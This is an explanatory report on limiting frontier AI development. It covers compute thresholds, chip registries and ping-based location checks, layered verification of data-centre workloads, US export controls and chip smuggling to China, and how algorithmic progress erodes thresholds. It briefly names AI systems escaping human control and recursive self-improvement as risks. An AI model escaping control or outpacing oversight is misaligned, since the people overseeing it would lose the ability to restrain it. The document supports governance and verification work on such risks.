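# Governing AI development over the coming decades: whether humans can keep imposing limits

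## What it means to impose limits on AI development

AI governance is the study and shaping of the laws, norms and institutions that affect how people research, build and use artificial intelligence. The survey *Advanced AI Governance* defines the field to include future systems as well as existing ones. One part of governance is limits on development, which are rules about which systems a company or state may build, how quickly, and by what methods. These limits mainly concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. Supporters of limits want protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and against AI systems that escape human control. Some worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Opponents of strict limits reply that the same technology could cure diseases and raise incomes,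 and that a country that holds back may let a rival take the lead.

### How developers make a frontier model

People write the instructions in an ordinary computer program, but a frontier model consists mostly of weights, billions or trillions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes training as repeatedly tweaking these numbers so that the model scores better on a task. The finished numbers are close to unreadable, so a regulator cannot check a model by inspecting them and has to test what the model does or control what goes into it.

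AI development requires chips, data, algorithms and the work of researchers. Chips supply compute, the computation used to build or run a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages and puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The table follows those stages and adds the kinds of rule a government could apply at each.

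| Stage | What happens | What it needs | Where a rule could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developers and data workers gather, clean and filter examples | Data and much human labour | Copyright and privacy law; a duty to remove dangerous knowledge |
| Pre-training | The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months | Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips | Chip sales and tracking; limits on compute; inspection of data centres |
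| Post-training | Developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good outputs | Moderate compute and much skilled labour | Required safety methods; outside assessors during training |
| System integration | Developers add tools, web access and content filters | Software engineering | Required safeguards |
| Deployment and release | The company uses the model itself, sells access to it or publishes the weights | Chips to run the model | Tests, licences and a power to block release |
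| Monitoring and updates | Developers collect feedback and fix faults | Sight of how customers use the model | Incident reports; orders to withdraw a model |

Pre-training is the hardest stage of AI development to hide, so it is a natural stage to regulate. A rule can set a training compute threshold, above which a developer must report a model, obtain a licence for it or not build it. Thresholds are attractive because training takes far more chips than inference, which is running a finished model. According to *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. Rules on training therefore have to cover a small number of very large sites, while rules on inference would have to cover a great many small ones.

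Once a model's weights exist, the problem becomes controlling copies of them. The top open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett regards proving to another party that every copy is gone as an unsolved problem. A government can still require strong security against theft or forbid publication, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after its release.

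Algorithms and researchers matter at every stage and are harder to regulate. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Developers have also found gains outside pre-training. Reasoning systems use extra compute when they run to work through intermediate steps before answering. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have managed it with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, because it needs an existing teacher, but it lets other developers follow at low cost.

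### Stopping, slowing, steering and controlling release

People who call for limits on AI can want quite different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes in detail what stopping would involve. States would forbid training runs above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that lets developers do more with less compute. People could keep using existing models. Aguirre wants to stop short of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans.

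*Slowing* AI development changes its speed without settling what is eventually built. This is now called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, began advocating it in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that pacing gives companies adequate time to make their models safe and gives outsiders time to confirm that they have. His plan relies on embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That would depend on how well researchers used the time.

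*Steering* means changing how AI is developed or what kind of system is built. A government might require certain safety techniques during training, or favour what Aguirre calls Tool AI, systems that can be very capable but do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. It could do either without slowing AI development.

*Controlling release* restricts who can use a model but not whether it is built. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes regulating frontier models somewhat as aviation authorities regulate aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. If a rule like this covers only public release, a developer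 may still train the model and use it internally, where outsiders know least about what companies are doing.

Barnett holds that steering or slowing AI development takes largely the same machinery as stopping it, since in each case a government must be able to monitor training. That seems right for any limit that has to hold against a developer who wants to cheat. It is less true of limits on release, where a government can achieve a good deal with a testing laboratory and a legal power to forbid sales, without tracking chips. Barnett also makes an exception for governments that accept lower assurance and rely on legal liability or companies' own reports. Where the aims do require the same monitoring, governments can start building it before they agree on an aim, but anyone who opposes a stop has reason to be wary of it because it would make a stop possible.

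### The capacity to restrain, and the will to use it

The capacity to restrain is a government's practical ability to slow, redirect or stop AI development *if it decides to*. Barnett's test is whether major governments could still restrict frontier development enough if they came to see its continuation as an unacceptable risk. A government that knows where all its AI chips are has this capacity even if it has no wish to interfere. If a government decides to act only a week after someone has posted a dangerous model's weights online, it has little capacity to do so.

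A state's capacity to limit AI development also depends on other states. A state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires verification, the checks by which one party confirms that another is keeping to a rule. A government may control every data centre on its own soil and still be unable to sustain limits because it cannot inspect its rival's data centres.

Writers disagree about whether political will or the ability to enforce limits is scarce. In March 2025, Aguirre called political and social will the key missing ingredient and considered enforcement feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Barnett fears that political will is going to come too late, after chips have spread and dangerous models exist. Will and ability also affect each other. As an economy and its armed forces come to depend on AI, restraint becomes politically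 harder, and this dependence can deepen while a government holds its powers in reserve.

### Recursive self-improvement and the speed of legislation

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. An AI system writes code, runs experiments and finds more efficient training methods. Developers use the results to build a better model, which does the next round of research faster. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this was starting to happen across the industry.

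AI development is hard for lawmakers to limit partly because it can be hard to detect. AI systems can make rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, as Barnett points out, so regulators who monitor large training runs may miss it. Restrictions on what human researchers may study are also much less effective when AI systems do the research.

Congress can take several years to act. If a bill took three years and efficiency improved at the past rates Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold at the slowest rate and 216,000-fold at the fastest before the law took effect. That range is too wide to support a forecast, but even the slowest rate would leave a fixed numerical threshold badly out of date, and AI self-improvement would speed up these gains.

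A legislature could let an agency revise the numbers as the technology changes, but this would give officials wide discretion over some very rich companies. Alternatively, it could limit AI self-improvement directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement".

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the difficulty of timing limits on a technology in 1980, long before modern AI. Early on, people can control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This happens because people and institutions have adjusted to the technology by then, and groups with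 an interest in its survival have formed around it.

Several writers have since restated the problem for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that in complex systems, acting early on limited information may prevent a harm that can no longer be prevented once more is known. The related term "pacing problem", as used in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), means the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change and is unrelated to pacing as a policy.

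Anthropic's record illustrates the dilemma. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company judged that detailed rules would probably miss the real risks, and it went on to support transparency laws instead. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation, and he worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well, and it explains why some are managed better than others by treating knowledge and control separately. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants, and in those cases regulators can catch up even if they start late. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to understand in advance, but they are concentrated in relatively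 few facilities or standardised designs run by competent organisations, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The hard cases include newly identified causes of harm and diffuse, weakly defined capabilities.

Frontier AI falls on both sides of that line. Training in a few giant data centres resembles nuclear power, at least in how easily a government could find it, but a copied model that can do almost any task belongs with the hard cases. According to the article, regulation that lags and then catches up works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe deny that this condition holds.

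Collingridge recommended keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. Barnett's case for preserving the capacity to restrain AI is similar, but the two differ on concentration. In Genus and Stirling's account, a society can change course more easily with many small units than with a few huge, capital-intensive ones. Barnett wants AI chips and chip factories to stay concentrated so that governments can watch them. Concentration makes a limit easier to enforce, but it also produces large companies with the money to lobby against one, a danger that Barnett lists.

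### What a horizon of decades adds

A rule that must last for decades has to withstand changes that a rule for next year can ignore, above all the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At the slowest rate that Barnett cites, ten years of algorithmic progress would cut that compute about 59,000-fold, so a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take two. Progress may well slow before then, but controls built around giant data centres cannot depend on that. New methods could also mean that regulators are limiting the wrong quantity. If developers learn to train a model across many small, scattered clusters, inspectors will learn little from the size of any single site.

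A new government can also revoke its predecessor's rules. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the summary of his administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* opens with encouraging innovation "by removing regulations".

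The remaining threat to these limits is new competitors. The United States and China now lead both AI and world politics, so a deal between them that their allies also joined could plausibly cover most frontier development. If more countries learn to build frontier models, or fewer follow either power, there will be more governments to persuade and more sites to check.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

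In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed completing multi-day projects independently and doing mathematics that requires novel insight as things AI could not do. AI systems now do both. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". He argued for a slower pace of development but still rejected a stop as infeasible and undesirable.

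Political leaders have begun to respond, though so far lightly. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and observed that the company calling loudest for restraint was also winning the race. Amodei's outline for binding legislation is still a proposal.

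## Tracking AI chips and checking what they are used for

Chips are the input to frontier models that governments can most easily control. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips must be made, shipped, housed and powered. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons for governing AI through its hardware. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A seller can withhold a chip from a buyer, which is much harder to do with an idea. People can measure and report computing power. Finally, a few firms dominate several key steps of chip production.

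The same paper acknowledges the weaknesses of this approach. A specialised model, such as one for military use, can be dangerous without much compute, and controls on chips will not catch it. Monitoring could leak commercial secrets or give too much power to whoever runs it. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing out of the system. That suits a policy aimed at frontier models, but it means hardware controls reach only large projects.

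### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, is the largest designer of AI chips, and analysts usually measure computing power in units of its H100 chip. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. Designers in both China and the West depend on software from three firms: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA.

Factories then use light to print the design onto silicon, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell them to China. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make nearly all leading AI chips.

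The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. A country with plenty of processors can therefore still be short of usable AI chips, which is roughly China's position.

Chips are harder to control once they leave the factory. Manufacturers build them into servers and sell the servers to cloud companies, AI developers and resellers in many countries. Barnett therefore thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold. He also thinks a way of making AI chips without giant factories is unlikely to appear soon, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. But a rule that has to last for decades could still be in force if such a method is developed.

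### Recording new chips and finding the old ones

Barnett proposes tracking chips from the factory. Governments could do this with the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues suggest. The registry could give each chip an ID when it is made and record every later sale, so a missing chip would leave a gap in the records.

Starting with new chips makes sense because the world's stock is growing so fast. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that pace, a registry that covered only new chips would include roughly 60% of the world's AI computing power after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three.

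The amount of computing power a secret project needs doesn't depend on the world total, so tracking nearly all chips may not be enough. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, which, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, means dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's. Figures from Epoch AI imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. If 1% of that stock went unrecorded, it would come to 200,000, twice the larger of the two cluster sizes that Barnett gives for training a frontier model. As production grows, the same 1% would amount to more computing power. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents, double the quarter before.

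Simply counting those missing chips overstates the threat, because someone would have to assemble them in one place or link them over a network. Barnett, drawing partly on Epoch AI's data, also notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips by performance, so inspectors could begin with a fairly short list of sites.

The remaining chips are harder to find. Smuggled chips may not appear in any sales or bank records. Governments that expect a ban have a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and armed forces may refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Barnett adds that even an honest government has to convince its rivals that nothing is hidden on its territory, which is much harder than counting the chips it knows about. He thinks chips in a few secret facilities would be a recoverable problem, given enough political will, but that a very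 wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible.

### Confirming where a chip is

A registry records where a chip is supposed to be. An inspector can visit to confirm that it is there, or the chip can transmit its location. The strictest option in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is a "ping-based" check, in which a chip signals its location when it comes online.

In the usual design for such a check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

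distance = 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is within 500 kilometres, or 750 if the signal travels at the speed of light in empty space. Either figure rules out mainland China. The method is useful because a slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. It is too coarse to identify a building, and it depends on the key staying secret. It also can't locate a chip that stays offline, though the lack of a reply may be a reason to investigate.

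Industry and Congress disagree about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Some public evidence supports Foster's position. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. However, that tool is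 for willing customers, while the tracking required by the bill would have to work even if a chip's owner tried to deceive it.

Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using the chip. A company in Beijing can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly place the chip in Malaysia.

### Checking what the chips run

An inspector who could see only a cluster's network traffic and power use could often tell whether it was being used for training or inference. In a large training run, each chip works through its share of a batch of examples, and then all the chips combine their results before the next step begins. Data therefore flows across the whole cluster at regular intervals, and power use tends to rise and fall in the same rhythm. For inference, a company serves customers by running many separate copies of a finished model on small groups of chips, and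 the groups exchange little data.

That would not be enough against an operator who disguised the work. Modern post-training also blurs the distinction between training and inference, because a developer may have the model produce huge numbers of trial answers, which is inference, and then use the results to adjust the weights, which is training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a system based on declarations. The operator declares every large job, and inspectors check that the declarations are true and account for all the chips. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

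So that inspectors can check a declaration, the operator would record the code, data and model for each job, preferably with technology that keeps them confidential. Inspectors would then choose pieces of the job and rerun them on a small cluster that both sides trust and guard. If the operator declared inference but was training a model, the rerun should not match the records. Inspectors could then test the declared model, for example to see whether it helps people make weapons.

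Inspectors also have to rule out undeclared work, which means comparing a site's estimated total computation with its declared jobs. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, and they average 40% of that speed. Over 30 days the site performs about 10^25 operations. If power readings imply that total but the declared jobs add up to only 8 × 10^24, inspectors should ask about the remaining fifth. The estimate has to be accurate, because a 5% error at this one site would leave 5 × 10^23 operations a month unexplained, and a large country has many sites.

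Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all of them. The table shows the state of each layer as they described it in July 2025.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common in ordinary cybersecurity; using them against a determined state raises unsolved problems |
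| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still have to design suitable taps, or identify existing ones, and work out the analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate total compute, and trusted clusters repeat samples of the declared work | Needs new sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better ways to detect faked records |
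| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to set up; results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents; results depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Has precedents, and a state can act alone; others find the evidence hard to check |

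The human methods are available now, while the technical ones are mostly components and designs. Two of the components are already widely used. Secure boot lets a chip start only approved software, and Confidential Computing protects data while a chip is processing it. Companies adopted them to keep out hackers. An international inspector faces a harder problem, because the chip's owner may be cheating and its manufacturer may belong to the rival state.

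A smaller technical difficulty is that repeating a job with the same model can give slightly different numbers, because chips round off and add in varying order. Inspectors need to know how much variation occurs without cheating before they can accuse anyone. Baker and colleagues set out options for controlling this variation.

They say they could outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, based on 18 expert interviews, a literature review and their own analysis. These methods are a good basis for a research programme, but they cannot replace tests in which skilled people try to break a working system. They expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until much more development is done. How soon a government could rely on these layers would depend largely on funding and pilot projects.

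The devices also create risks. A tap that monitors everything a data centre does would make it easier to steal models, and one government might use it to watch another's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest having both sides vet the devices and using them only at very large sites.

### Switching chips off

If two governments cannot agree on a trustworthy monitor, they can still check that each other's AI chips are off. Barnett describes this as a last resort, in which each state switches off or physically disconnects its chips and lets the other's inspectors confirm it. The inspectors don't have to read code or tell training from inference, and the owner can switch the chips on again if the agreement ends.

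The method is crude because it stops useful work along with dangerous work. Hospitals, programmers and anyone else who relies on a model running on those chips would lose access to it. Rental prices roughly indicate the cost. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) lists a late-November price of $7.19 an hour for one Nvidia B300, a recent high-end chip. At that price, 100,000 idle B300s would mean about $17 million a day in lost rent, or $6.3 billion a year. Customers would probably lose more than that, since the work is worth more to them than the rent they pay, and a large shutdown would also raise the price of the remaining capacity.

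Sastry and colleagues discuss a more selective option, chips that let an authority enforce a rule remotely or that require several parties to approve a risky training run. These could leave ordinary users unaffected, but whoever held the controls could cripple another country's computing. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any such action. Governments may be unwilling to buy chips with this feature.

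### Export controls as a live test

No state has built a full system for tracking AI chips and checking what they are used for, but the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions are run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department responsible for export controls. They aim to preserve an American lead and do not limit AI development in general. But they show how well a rich, highly motivated government can track AI hardware when buyers have strong reasons to evade it.

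The early rules had technical gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that BIS relied too heavily on the speed of the links between chips, which manufacturers could understate or adjust after the sale, and that officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. BIS has since revised the rules repeatedly, and smuggling has become the larger concern.

Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China are rough because the trade is hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. Its median is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China. The low end is the best supported, since indictments and investigative reporting already point to nearly 300,000. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites a separate estimate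 of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. By December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman were writing in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the server and cooling, that would be around a million H100s. The methods and dates differ, but all three estimates are in the hundreds of thousands or higher.

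Trade records offer indirect evidence that chips are smuggled to China through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, so the gap proves little by itself. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) also identifies shipment through Southeast Asia as a likely route, along with purchases by universities.

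The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows how hard it can be to locate chips after a sale. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them, more than a third. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Even if no chips were smuggled, Nvidia could not at first locate all the chips held by one of its big customers. A registry with location checks could settle this kind of dispute quickly.

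These leaks account for a large share of China's AI computing power but a small share of the world's. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, China had about 2 million, or a tenth of the world total that Epoch's figures imply for April 2026. The controls may therefore have preserved a wide American lead despite heavy leakage. But the same leakage would defeat a limit meant to prevent *any* dangerous training run.

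### Closing the rental gap

Chinese companies could also use American chips legally by renting them abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to receive advanced chips, but the same firm could use such chips if someone else owned them. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed the licence requirement in May 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

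A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that it will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials judge applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, although American companies do not need one if they report their shipments.

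"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is less than a tenth of the smaller cluster size that Barnett gives for frontier training, which leaves regulators a good margin. The rule counts data centres that share workloads as a single system, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold just by splitting the work between buildings.

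The rule's weak point is that it depends on what a data centre "knows". The data centre has to work out who ultimately owns each customer, and the smuggling cases involve many obscure firms that ordered far more chips than they had any clear use for. BIS requires thorough checks on customers, including their indirect owners, but it has less power over a foreign data centre that ignores the rule. It can mainly threaten to cut off future chips, and that threat is strong as long as American chips are the best available.

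Early reports suggest that the rule could slow Chinese developers. People familiar with Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until 2027. These are anonymous forecasts made a week after the rule began, and one of the sources blamed part of Z.AI's delay on American companies' defences against distillation. Z.AI also released a smaller model that week, with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models about three times the size. If that is right, scarcity is already pushing developers towards methods that need fewer chips.

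It is also unclear how much of Moonshot's computing power is legal and foreign. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused the company of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using such chips in Thailand (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot rents banned servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents. A rule about foreign data centres would not cover chips already inside China.

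Congress is considering going further. The Chip Security Act, which includes location checks, is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill. The House passed a separate measure, the Remote Access Security Act, on January 12, 2026. It would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote access itself, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains, whereas the November rule attaches conditions to the chip. The act would give the control a firmer legal basis and cover cloud services more directly. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expects cloud companies to need stricter checks on their customers' identities.

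The history of the controls gives reason to doubt that they will last. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS moved sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review in January 2026. In November, BIS tightened the rules on renting. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice for Washington between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts something in between. A government will find it hard to persuade others to build lasting institutions around a control that it may trade away in its next negotiation.

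### Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

Critics argue that export controls are self-defeating in the long run, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its chips. There is evidence for this. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese makers held 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. China's factories have also surprised American officials. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well ahead of the 14-to-16-nanometre level at which the controls were supposed to hold China.

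Defenders reply that market share is a poor guide when one competitor is not allowed to sell its best products, and that the better measure is how much computing power China can make. Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of those Nvidia chips were weakened to comply with the controls, but Chinese developers still ordered them in large numbers. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory and lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are also hard to fix with money alone. However, these production figures are two years old, and Huawei was already planning to expand.

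Beijing was also pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. Its recent behaviour suggests that looser American rules alone would not restore Nvidia's position. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland under the new American licences.

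The export controls seem to restrict China now while giving it more reason to escape them later. That may serve the United States well over five years, but the critics have the stronger case over several decades, because a complete Chinese supply chain would end America's ability to withhold chips. Chips could still be tracked, since they would presumably still come from a few enormous factories, but only with the Chinese government's consent.

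A ban works against a registry because a firm that can get chips only by hiding them will not declare them, and inspectors will later have to find each smuggled server. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how exported chips are used, the United States could replace some of its blanket bans with sales on condition of inspection. American companies would earn more and fewer buyers would have a reason to hide their chips, but this arrangement depends on monitoring equipment that engineers have not finished.

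## Limits on training compute and how better algorithms weaken them

Governments are still arguing about how to track chips, but several have already written laws that impose extra duties on developers who use more than a set number of operations to train a model. This limit is called a training compute threshold.

Developers can estimate the total before they start. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training data:

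training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector can compare that figure with the hardware's capacity. A cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so it would need about three and a half months to train this model.

### Why lawmakers chose compute, and what the numbers trigger

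Training compute is a rough guide to capability, because models have tended to improve predictably as developers use more of it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) adds several practical reasons for basing limits on it. Auditors can verify the figure after training, and because large runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Perhaps most usefully for a regulator, developers know the figure before training, so their duties can begin before a dangerous model exists, whereas a capability test requires a model to test.

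Pistillo and colleagues see a compute threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be. They also want any law that uses a threshold to include a way to update it.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests |
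| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A public report on each new model and notice of critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |

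None of these laws forbids a model because of its size. In the EU, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk or change the threshold itself. In California, a state agency must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

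California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which applied to models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest models could give the public false confidence while smaller ones became just as dangerous.

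### How fast a threshold erodes

If a capability needs C operations today and algorithmic progress improves efficiency g-fold a year, then after t years it needs

C ÷ g^t.

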